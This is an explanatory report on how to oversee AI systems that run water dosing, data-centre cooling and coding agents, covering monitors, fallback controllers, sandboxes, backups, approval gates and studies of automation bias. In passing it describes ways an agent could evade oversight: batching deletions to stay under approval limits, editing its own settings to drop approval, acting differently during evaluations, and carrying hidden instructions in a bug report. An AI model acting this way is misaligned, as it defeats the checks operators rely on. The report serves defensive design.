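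Suppose that chlorine in the tank at the water works has to stay between 0.5 and 4 milligrams per litre, and that fresh water replaces 2% of the tank every five minutes. If the water mixes well and no chlorine is used up, then

chlorine in five minutes = 0.98 × chlorine now + 0.02 × dose

The simple controller always doses 1.5. From any level in the safe region, this moves the tank steadily towards 1.5, so the level never leaves the region. Because the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the monitor allows a command only if it predicts a level of 3.9 or less. (These figures are invented.)

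The tank is now at 3.85, and the AI system asks for a dose of 8:

0.98 × 3.85 + 0.02 × 8 = 3.93

This is above 3.9, so the monitor switches to the simple controller:

0.98 × 3.85 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 3.80

If the AI system had requested 5, the highest dose the pump's controller accepts, the prediction would have been 3.87 and the monitor would have allowed the command. The controller should also reject a request for 8, but the monitor would catch it if the controller's bound failed.

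The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the level dropped below 3.9, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. It might instead wait until the level falls below 3, which takes just under two hours at a dose of 1.5.

Delays make the design harder. If the pump takes ten minutes to change over, the dose of 8 continues during that time and the tank reaches 4.01. The monitor therefore has to predict further ahead and intervene sooner. But if it intervenes too readily, the AI system will hardly ever be in control, and staff may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

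More seriously, the simple controller is safe only under the assumptions engineers used to verify it. Their calculation left out the chlorine that dirt in the water uses up, so when the river turns muddy, a dose of 1.5 may leave too little chlorine to kill germs. Engineers could let the safe dose depend on how muddy the water is, but the controller would then need another sensor and be less simple.

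A single command can ruin a database with no gradual warning, but an automated guard can test the command first. The guard runs it inside a transaction, which keeps the change provisional, and counts the records that would change. If the agent meant to delete one order and the count is 40,000, the guard cancels the transaction and the data stays as it was. However, this check can't determine whether 50 new prices are correct.

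### Proving that the guard works

A guard is software too, so it can have bugs. Testing shows how it behaves on the inputs tried. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers, and a computer checks each step. Formal verification used to be too expensive for most organisations. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

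AI has made such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the programs meet them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and show that, for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

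The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that the program that checks proofs is small and itself verified, so if an AI model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

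Claude's proofs apply to compiled programs for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, which is harder to model and much more widely used. Because both projects verify the compiled program, a compiler bug can't undermine the result.

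A guard is a good candidate for formal verification because it is short and its job is easy to state. For the chlorine monitor, the specification might require that for every sensor reading and every requested dose, the output is between 0.5 and 5, and is 1.5 whenever the predicted level is above 3.9. The no-crash proofs also matter because a guard has to read messages from the AI system, and a memory error in the code that reads them could let an attacker take over the guard. If proofs were easy to produce, a company could also verify the guard again after every update.

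The proof does not show whether 3.9 was the right number. If an engineer types 39 instead, the verified guard will allow 39, as specified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. The record of aviation accidents supports this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

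Aviation got that record mainly through slow, expensive reviews and testing, with very little formal verification. Cheaper proofs could bring a small utility or an online shop closer to the same standard, but they would not help it choose the limits. If the same AI model writes the guard, the specification and the proof, all three may contain the same misunderstanding, so an engineer who knows the plant should at least read the specification.

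### A cooling plant under AI control

Google used several of these layers together on a live plant in 2018. Two years earlier, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment. Operators learned from it but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described the next version, which changed the settings itself.

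Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in, checked the rest against the operators' list of safety constraints, and sent the best one to the data centre. The local control system then checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI system violated a constraint, control moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time.

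Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, some of which are not independent of each other. Automatic failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules all belong to one layer, the return to conventional control. The check in the data centre is the most valuable addition, because it still works if the cloud system fails or comes under an attacker's control. It would help less against a false temperature reading if it and the cloud check relied on the same sensor.

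For safety, Google kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao called the system safe and dependable but did not report how many failovers or constraint violations occurred, so their account is weak evidence of how well the layers worked.

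Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) described a successor in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a maker of building systems, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI system and Trane's conventional controller. Under the AI system, cooling used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

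The AI system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what happened in the plant afterwards. It could guarantee the constraints on its actions because it generated up to 100,000 possible actions at each step and considered only those that met them. Meeting the other 24 depended on predictions. Suppose chilled water has to stay below 8°C, and the model predicts 7.6°C for some action with an uncertainty of 0.3°C. If the system adds twice the uncertainty as a safety margin, it gets 8.2°C and rejects the action. This protects the building only if the prediction and its uncertainty are roughly right. In practice, the system met these constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's.

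Writing down the constraints was difficult because the facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left the AI system with no permitted action. At other times they forbade actions that the conventional controller was taking without trouble. Some sensors also drifted, stuck at one value, or reported physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only by watching closely or by noticing that the AI system was no longer in control.

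It is unclear how far this approach has spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two sites as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that AI is increasingly common in data-centre cooling, but the published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator would save.

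### Isolation in a test environment

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the cooling plant, so their system had to learn from the real one. In the historical data, the conventional controller had almost always chosen the same settings, and the model had learned to predict energy use without taking the settings into account. This went unnoticed for a while because the model's average error looked good, but the model would have been useless for choosing between settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

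Software is much easier to copy than a cooling plant. The company with the coding agent can create a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and put a copy of the code and some invented customer records in it. The machine holds no passwords for the live systems, and network rules block every connection except one to a server with software packages. The agent can delete anything on this machine. When the agent finishes, only its proposed code leaves the machine, and the company discards the rest.

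This isolation fails if someone leaves a working password in the copied code, or if the package server gives access to the rest of the network. It also can't make the finished code safe. A change that does no harm in the test environment may delete real records once the company installs it on the live system. A command that takes a second on 1,000 invented orders may block the live database for an hour when it runs on several million.

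Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence for an AI agent than for ordinary software such as a pump controller. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation. Isolation still limits the damage an agent can do while it is contained, however it behaves.

### Recovery

Recovery has to work after every other layer has failed, so it can't depend on anything the agent controls. If the coding agent's login can delete backups, one bad command or one attacker can destroy the data and the backups together. The company should keep the backups under a separate account whose password the agent never sees. It can also use storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period, such as 30 days, even by an administrator.

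The older the latest copy, the more data the company loses. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 orders a day, evenly spread, and backs up its data at midnight. If the agent empties the table at six in the evening, the backup lacks 1,500 orders. Many databases also keep a log of every change. If the company copies that log to the protected account every five minutes, staff can restore the midnight backup and replay the log to just before the bad command, losing about seven orders at most.

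Rolling back to a backup works best for damage that someone notices quickly. If the agent has been writing slightly wrong prices for six weeks and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every backup contains wrong prices. Even with older backups, a rollback would remove six weeks of correct orders, so staff would have to find and repair the bad records one by one. A backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete, and the only way to find out beforehand is to practise restoring it.

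Making changes in stages leaves less to repair if a change is faulty. The company can give the agent's new code to 1% of customers first, wait a day, and extend it to everyone only if the error rate hasn't risen. A water company with many plants can update the dosing model at one plant before the others. Staging works poorly for rare faults, because a fault that affects 1 order in 10,000 will probably not appear among the 20 orders that 1% of customers place in a day.

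Rolling back a physical system means returning to an earlier way of running it. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need. The conventional controller can also deteriorate if nobody maintains it. This was hardly a risk in the trials with Trane, because the conventional controller ran the plant every other day. A water works could do something similar by switching to manual dosing for one shift a month, though the plant would run less efficiently during that shift.

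## Which actions should need a person's approval, and what must that person be able to do?

An automatic guard can count how many orders a command would delete, but it can't determine whether the company wants them deleted. A person often can, but people are slower and more expensive than software, so an organisation has to choose which actions to send to them.

### Sorting the actions

Whether an action should need a person's approval depends on how much harm it could do if it's wrong, whether staff can undo it, and how long they have to step in before the harm occurs. Here is one way to sort some actions from the water works and the online shop.

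| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time to step in | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the chlorine dose within its fixed range | Moderate | Partly | Hours | The system acts and the operator watches |
| Release suspect water from the tank to the town | Severe | No | Very little once the valve opens | Approval |
| Widen the dose range or switch off the trip | Severe | Partly | Uncertain | Blocked for the AI system |
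| Read code or run tests on a copy | Almost none | Yes | Not needed | None |
| Correct the address on one order | Small | Yes | Usually a day or more | Staff check samples afterwards |
| Delete or change many orders | Severe | Partly | Under a second | Approval |
| Delete backups or change its own permissions | Severe | No | Under a second | Blocked for the AI system |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can apply such a list in a fixed order. The software checks for forbidden actions first, then for those that need no approval, and sends everything else to a person, including commands nobody anticipated. Broad categories stop many harmless actions, while very detailed ones are hard to maintain.

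*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of this kind for scientific computing. Its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval, but they need approval to submit a computing job or write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers restricted writing there because the directory also holds the agent's own settings, and an agent that could edit those might remove the need for approval.

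Sometimes it is better to replace a dangerous action with a safer one than to ask a person to approve it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across many servers. Under these rules, the servers reject any request from an agent to delete a running program. The agent must instead propose the deletion as a change to a shared file, so colleagues can review it and use the file's history to reverse it. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

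A person can also intervene after the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for medium risks, the agent should notify the user and leave perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This protects only users who are looking at the screen. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another option, in which the agent runs alone until a warning sign, such as low confidence or sensitive data, makes it stop and ask.

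### Who sets the threshold

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. If the agent makes this decision and the coding agent mistakes the live database for the test copy, it will classify a deletion as harmless and go ahead without asking. This is a common-cause failure, because the same mistake makes the action dangerous and bypasses the approval check. An attacker could produce the same result with a bug report that describes the deletion as routine cleaning.

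*Magentic-UI* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether a proposed action needs approval. The model is instructed to consider whether the action is hard to undo or affects privacy, and to require approval when unsure. This can cover actions that nobody listed in advance, but the model could also wrongly skip an approval. A company could keep the benefit and avoid most of that danger by always requiring approval for a fixed list of actions and letting the model require it for others.

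Thresholds that adjust themselves carry a similar risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* mentions systems that learn from the user, so that someone who always approves web searches is no longer asked about them. That seems fine for web searches, but a user who approves deletions out of habit would teach the system to stop asking about those too.

An agent can also avoid the approval requirement without trying to. If any command that changes more than 100 orders needs approval, an agent that works in batches of 100 can change 40,000 orders without ever requesting it. The limit should therefore apply to the day's total as well as to each command.

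### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule helps with the cases in between. Review pays when

chance of harm × loss × detection rate > cost of the review

Suppose 1 command in 1,000 of a certain kind would do harm, the loss would be $500,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones. (These figures are invented.) Each review then saves on average

0.001 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $400

Suppose a review costs $20 of someone's time and prevents a loss in 8 of every 10,000 cases. If the loss would be $1,000, the review saves an average of 80 cents and wastes more than $19. The review breaks even when the loss would be $25,000, and it is clearly worth doing when the loss would be much larger.

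The detection rate is hard to know in advance, and experiments on it come later in the report. The exact rate hardly matters for the $500,000 command, because the review would be worth its cost even if the reviewer caught only 1 harmful command in 20. It matters much more for a $30,000 loss, where a fall from 80% to 60% makes the review cost more than it saves.

Only errors that every other layer would miss should count towards the reviewer's detection rate. For example, if a database already blocks every command the reviewer would refuse, the review prevents no additional errors.

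The loss should be what remains after recovery. In the earlier example of the emptied orders table, the midnight backup lacked 1,500 orders. If each is worth $50 and the outage costs another $5,000, the loss is $80,000, and reviewing the command saves $64. If the company also copies the database's log every five minutes, it loses only about seven orders. The loss falls to $5,350 and the review saves about $4, so the company might reasonably drop the review. Better recovery can therefore reduce the amount of review people have to do, provided that staff have tested the recovery process.

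A review costs more than the reviewer's time, because reviewers also refuse some good commands. If they wrongly refuse 2 in 100, and each refusal causes $300 of extra work, that adds about $6 to every review. The total cost also depends on how many commands need review. At $20 each, reviewing all 288 daily doses at the water works would cost $5,760 a day, or about $2.1 million a year.

For cheap, frequent actions, the company can check a sample. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar in Germany, notes that monitoring may cover every output or only selected ones. Checking 1 address change in 100 costs 20 cents per change on average. It won't stop most individual errors, but it shows how often they happen, which the company needs to know to apply the rule.

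The rule works badly where the chance of harm is unknown or can change suddenly. An attacker who takes over the agent could raise that chance from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. A company using the rule may also be tempted to count only its own losses, even though much of the harm falls on the people who drink the water or lose their private data. For the actions that could do the most harm, a company should require approval regardless of the calculation.

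### Does the person have enough time?

A person watching a system can prevent harm only if the process leaves them enough time to act. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants to examine how long drivers took to steer, brake or press a button after an alert or a hazard.

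Across 520 group averages, drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to take over. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they were given more time, by 1.35 seconds in direct comparisons. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

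Designing a car around the average response time of 2.72 seconds would be a mistake, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the average leaves out anyone who never responded. A fast response can also be a bad one, such as a violent swerve. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers faced no risk of injury. Zhang and colleagues write that their results can't show how much time is safe.

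*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Each manufacturer's average time fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Estimates of how much time an alert saves differ even more. Zhang and colleagues found that it saved about 0.6 seconds compared with no alert, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at about 65%.

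Liang and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time the process allows − time the person needs

A negative buffer is dangerous. Liang and colleagues recommend a small positive one, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

At the water works, suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to notice an alarm and reach the screen, 10 to check the reading against another sensor, and 5 to decide and switch to manual. The pump then takes 10 minutes to change over, for a total of 30 minutes. The AI system is stuck at 5 milligrams per litre, the highest dose the controller accepts, and the tank must not go above 4. By the formula from the previous section, the level takes about 100 minutes to rise from 3.5 to 4, but only about 25 from 3.9. An alarm at 3.5 therefore leaves about 70 minutes to spare, while an alarm at 3.9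 comes about 5 minutes too late.

The operator has this much time only because of the hard limit. If the controller accepted a dose of 50, the tank could go from 2 to above 4 in less than 15 minutes, and no alarm setting would leave enough time.

The coding agent's buffer is always negative because the command finishes before anyone can read it. An approval gate solves this by making the process wait. Where the process can't wait, as in emergency braking, the protection has to be automatic.

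### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Having enough time doesn't by itself make an overseer effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer can reduce risk only if four conditions hold.

The overseer needs the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option, because pressing it makes no difference. Rules and managers can also take away this power. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes software that Poland's job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

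They also need enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, of what the system is doing, which risks it poses, and what each possible response would do. Even a skilled developer lacks this knowledge if they see only the words "remove duplicates" and a "yes" button.

Self-control means that the person can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. (What long hours of watching do to people is the subject of a later section.)

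Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. The EDPS paper gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to people on welfare. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. At the online shop, a developer who has promised to finish by Friday has a reason to approve whatever the agent asks for, so a colleague without that deadline would be a better reviewer. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers can't rule out bad intentions, but making the work more satisfying could make good ones more likely.

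Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A company that blames an operator who lacked one of these is using that operator as a scapegoat.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how restricting people's choices affects this feeling of responsibility. They had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone run into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left all six, four, two or one of them available. People with a single option decided faster and chose correctly more often, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. People with two or four options felt about as responsible as those with all six.

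The better accuracy came from the set-up, because the AI system always left the right action available until a final round in which every action led to a crash. In real use, the only available option may be the wrong one. Participants could reject every option but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about how people feel than about how well professionals would perform. Still, people probably won't exercise much judgement at an approval step if rejecting an action achieves nothing.

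The four conditions are useful for finding out why oversight fails but less useful for predicting how well it will work, because words such as "sufficient" don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues chose this vagueness deliberately, since different jobs need different amounts. In the cost rule, the conditions affect the detection rate. If one is missing completely, the detection rate falls to about zero and the company pays $20 each time for almost no benefit.

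### Oversight beyond the single action

An operator who corrects the same bad dose three nights in a row has not fixed the faulty model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers.

In real-time oversight, a person deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. The operator at the water works who can switch to manual control does this, as does the developer at the shop's approval gate. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system itself. A process engineer might compare a month of doses with laboratory results and have the model retrained. At the shop, an administrator might notice that reviewers keep refusing the same kind of command and remove it from the agent's login.

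Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A water quality officer could order the plant to return to conventional control if its records don't meet drinking water rules. One person may work in more than one layer, but someone has to make sure the operator's reports reach the engineer.

Overseers in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues list what can go wrong in it. The information may be missing or late, or the person may overlook or misread it. The person may also lack the authority or skill to act, or the action may be too slow or expensive to use. A plant manager can check each alarm against this list. A clearer screen won't help if the operator can already see a bad dose but needs a manager's signature to switch to manual.

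The framework comes with a template for writing down who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues, who designed the template, filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two people shared the oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues didn't measure whether using the template prevents harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems in which many agents interact.

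### What a good approval gate looks like

A reviewer at an approval gate needs to see the exact action, its consequences, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent alone. They also need a real way to refuse, and the action must not go ahead if nobody answers. In the two examples below, a coding agent proposes deleting duplicate orders, and an AI system at a water works recommends releasing water that staff held back after a dosing fault.

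| Part of the gate | Deleting orders | Releasing water |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The full command and the name of the live database | Open the outlet valve and release 3,000 cubic metres |
| Separate evidence | The database's own count of affected orders, with 20 examples | A second chlorine sensor and a laboratory sample |
| Consequences | 40,000 orders disappear, and restoring them takes three hours | The water can't be recalled, and the town has another 12 hours of supply |
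| Ways to refuse | Refuse, or run the command on the test copy first | Keep the valve closed, or ask for another sample |
| If nobody answers | The request expires after an hour | The valve stays closed, and the software calls the duty manager after 30 minutes |

The agent's own summary might read "removes a few duplicate orders", either through an honest mistake or because of hidden instructions in a bug report. A reviewer who sees only that summary will probably approve the action. The count of 40,000 comes from a provisional run in the database, so the agent can't influence it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend checking agents' reports against independent monitoring.

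Good evidence can come too late if the reviewer has already accepted the agent's account. Sterz and colleagues discuss research in which people judged a case somewhat more independently when they had to think about it before making a final decision, although they liked the system less. The gate could ask the developer to type how many orders the command should delete before it displays the count. Someone who types 12 and then sees 40,000 is unlikely to approve the command. The extra effort makes sense only for rare and serious actions.

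Approval should cover only the command shown on the screen. If the agent changes the command afterwards, the software has to ask for approval again. The data can also change, so the software should recount the affected orders just before deleting them and cancel the deletion if the number has changed.

Refusing should be about as easy as approving. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must write a report each time they override a system may let a bad output through because they can't explain their doubts well enough. A company that wants explanations could ask for one line whether the person approves or refuses.

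When nobody answers an approval request, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) allows an organisation either to end the request or to hold it. Ending it is safer for the database, because if a developer approves a held request the next morning, the command may no longer fit the data. The agent can always make a new request.

At the water works, doing nothing is safe only for a while. The closed valve protects the town for 12 hours, but then people start to run out of water, so the software calls the duty manager after 30 minutes. Ordinary dose changes don't need approval, because an unanswered request would leave the old dose in place.

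## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

The rule for when a review is worth doing depends on how often the reviewer catches a harmful action, which the previous section assumed was 80% of the time. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving doctors deliberately wrong computer advice, and many of the doctors did much worse than 80%. A detection rate also means little by itself, because a reviewer could catch every harmful action by refusing everything.

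### Spotting errors and objecting to them

Signal detection theory describes how people look for something faint or rare, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones) from their readiness to object (how little suspicion they need before refusing). Two developers may be equally good at recognising a bad command, but one may refuse anything that looks odd while the other refuses only when nearly certain.

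Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones.

- harmful actions rejected: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- harmless actions rejected: 0.05 × 9,990 = about 500

Only 8 of about 508 rejections (1.6%) are right, because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one and 5% of the harmless ones are wrongly rejected.

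These rejections can still be worth making. With the costs from the previous section, 10,000 reviews at $20 each cost $200,000, and 500 wrong refusals at $300 each add $150,000. The wrong refusals raise the loss at which a review breaks even from $25,000 to about $44,000.

Sensitivity has a standard measure:

sensitivity = z(share of harmful actions rejected) − z(share of harmless actions rejected)

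Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so the sensitivity is about 2.5. Someone who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. The table compares reviewers who have the same sensitivity but differ in how readily they object, and one with better evidence.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions rejected | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Rejections that are right |
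|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 1% | 56% | 100 | 5% |
| As in the example | 5% | 80% | 500 | 1.6% |
| Quick to object | 20% | 95% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Better evidence | 1% | 80% | 100 | 7% |

Telling a reviewer to be more careful may only make them quicker to object, so they catch more harm but raise many more false alarms. Better evidence, such as the database's own count of affected orders, can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through.

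### Rare errors are easier to miss

The reviewer in the example is right about once in every 63 objections. After a few weeks of objecting to harmless commands and annoying colleagues, most people would probably start to object less.

Psychologists call a similar pattern the prevalence effect. In laboratory studies where people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, they miss a larger share of the weapons when only a few bags contain one. They give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a weapon. Much of the effect seems to come from needing stronger evidence, so people can miss more weapons without becoming any worse at recognising them. If the reviewer in the example became similarly reluctant to object, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 56%.

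Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that people often stop examining a system's output critically once they see it as highly reliable. Improving an AI system therefore reduces its errors but may also reduce the share of them that people catch. For example, if a system makes 10 errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 2 get through. The same number get through if an improved system makes 4 errors and the reviewer catches only 50%.

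This also makes the experiments below hard to apply to rare disasters. To get enough data from a few dozen busy doctors, researchers usually make the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, which is hundreds of times the 1 in 1,000 rate in the example.

### What wrong advice does to experts

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

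Romeo and Conti report a similar experiment in which 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Half were cardiology fellows, doctors training as heart specialists.

| Readers | Correct without wrong advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
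| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating on a mammogram isn't always a missed cancer, because the scale has several degrees of suspicion. Still, these figures are far worse than the 1 failure in 10 that process safety engineers allow for an operator who responds to an alarm. That operator already knows there is a problem, while a reviewer has to find a reason to doubt a recommendation that seems sound.

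People's failure to catch wrong advice doesn't seem to depend much on whether it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. According to Romeo and Conti, the radiologists in that experiment rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. So a reviewer who says they don't trust an AI system may be no better protected from its mistakes than one who does.

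People also find it harder to notice what a system has left out. Romeo and Conti cite five experiments on finding objects in images, in which people had more trouble when the software missed a target than when it marked something harmless. At the waterworks, an operator would probably notice an absurd dose more easily than an alarm's failure to sound.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 American clinicians on written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, any combination of them or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians chose treatments for three patients on their own and then for six with predictions from an AI model. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction the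 researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

For the conditions that the AI model got wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% without AI to 50% with it. When shown the wrong predictions, they gave the treatment to 59% of patients who needed it and 55% of those who didn't, compared with 69% and 40% without AI. The wrong predictions made them worse at telling the two groups apart, and changing how readily they objected could not have fixed that.

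### Trials with language models

Language models produce fluent explanations, which could make their mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

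Physicians who saw the error-free recommendations scored 85% on average, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

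The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Twenty hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

Two trials that used the AI's naturally occurring errors had more favourable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared diagnoses of lung tissue with and without AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. AI help made readers less accurate in 32 readings, 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Overall, AI help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5.

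The harm was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. We can't tell from the 12 readings how many of the 120 errors the readers caught, because readers may have been wrong about some of the same samples without the AI's help.

The other trial tested a language model called AMIE on patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with and without it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the trial's report, reports that the cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. When a cardiologist oversaw the model, the cardiologist caught most hallucinations, and assessments contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5% figure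 comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare, and others covered defence, finance, hiring and public administration. One study, in which 9,000 people identified aircraft, supplied nearly half of the participants. Most experiments counted how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. Others counted how often people changed their answer to match the system's, or measured how far their answers moved towards it.

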